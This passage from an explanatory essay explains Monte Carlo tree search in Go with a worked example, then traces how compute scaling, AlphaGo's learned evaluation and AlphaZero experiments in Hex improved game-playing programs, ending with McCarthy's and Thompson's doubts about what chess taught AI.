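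3. It plays random moves from there until the game is over.
4. It records the result for every position along the way.

To choose a move in the first step, a common rule adds a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried:

wins ÷ tries + c × √(ln(total tries) ÷ tries).

The programmer chooses c, which sets the size of the bonus. Here is an example after 100 games, with c set to 1:

| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
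|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C keeps losing, its total falls and the program goes back to A and B. Over thousands of games, the program spends most of its time on the best moves and looks further ahead along them.

This method gave Go programs a reliable way to use faster computers. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5 ÷ √n after n games, so playing four times as many games halves the error. Tests of Monte Carlo programs between 2008 and 2011 found that doubling the number of random games added roughly 100 rating points, and less at higher levels. Better programming also mattered, since the program FatMan needed 1,024 random games per move to play as well as MoGo did with 64.

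Monte Carlo programs soon played as well as a strong amateur on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, the best programs then improved by about one amateur rank a year until at least 2012.

On the typical AI researcher's computer of the 1980s, the method would have been almost useless on a full board. Computers were probably fast enough for a useful program from the mid-1990s, so for about ten years Go programs were held back more by the lack of the method than by slow hardware. Suppose a random game lasts 300 moves and, as a guess, each move takes 1,000 instructions. A 1-MIPS computer could then play 600 games in three minutes, or between two and three for each of the 250 possible moves, which is far too few to tell good moves from bad ones. A 100-MIPS computer could play 60,000 games in the same time, or 240 per move.

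### What learned evaluation added

Random games are a crude way to judge a position, because players who move at random miss obvious replies. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks trained on a large number of games. One network estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position, which provides the quick score that earlier Go programs lacked. Another picks out likely moves. If it narrows 250 moves to ten at each turn, a six-ply search covers a million lines instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁴.

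AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue to play. Training its networks took additional compute. AlphaGo as built therefore probably needed twenty years of hardware improvements, but a 1990s Go program would have had no comparable way to use the same hardware.

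In the same study, each tenfold increase in compute since 1990 is associated with 246 more rating points in Go, or about 74 per doubling. This is almost the same as in chess, but compute accounts for only 49% of the differences between Go programs, compared with 88% for chess. Go programs with similar amounts of compute could differ by hundreds of points. The 74 points are an average over programs that used three different approaches, so doubling the speed of a 1995 program might not have helped that much.

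Andy Jones made a cleaner measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), by training many versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns entirely by playing itself. The game was Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A version with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Odds of two to one correspond to

400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120 points per doubling.

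The gain was the same for every board size Jones tried, and strength rose smoothly. Jones also found that a program with less training could make up for it by searching longer during play. Neumann and Gros found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Once programs could learn their own evaluation, therefore, more compute improved them predictably in several games, without anyone having to write a new scoring formula for each. In Go, compute became the main constraint only after people had found methods that could use it.

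### Whether chess taught anything about intelligence

Many AI researchers took up chess because they hoped it would help them understand thinking. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that computer chess became a quest to get the most power out of hardware and software. McCarthy regretted this, although the idea of alpha-beta pruning goes back to his own group. People had called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. McCarthy said computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing.

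Ken Thompson shared some of this disappointment. In a 1990 foreword, which appears in *ComputerChess History*, he described the strongest chess programs as intensive applications of technology and known techniques. He hoped Go would serve AI as the fruit fly had served genetics, which chess had failed to do.

The objection does not change the measurements, but it limits what we can conclude from them about the rest of AI. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, and its scoring formula was useless even for other board games. Go came closer to what Thompson had hoped for, because it led to a learning program that could master several games. But all these games have complete rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games and score each one, which nobody could do for translation or common sense.
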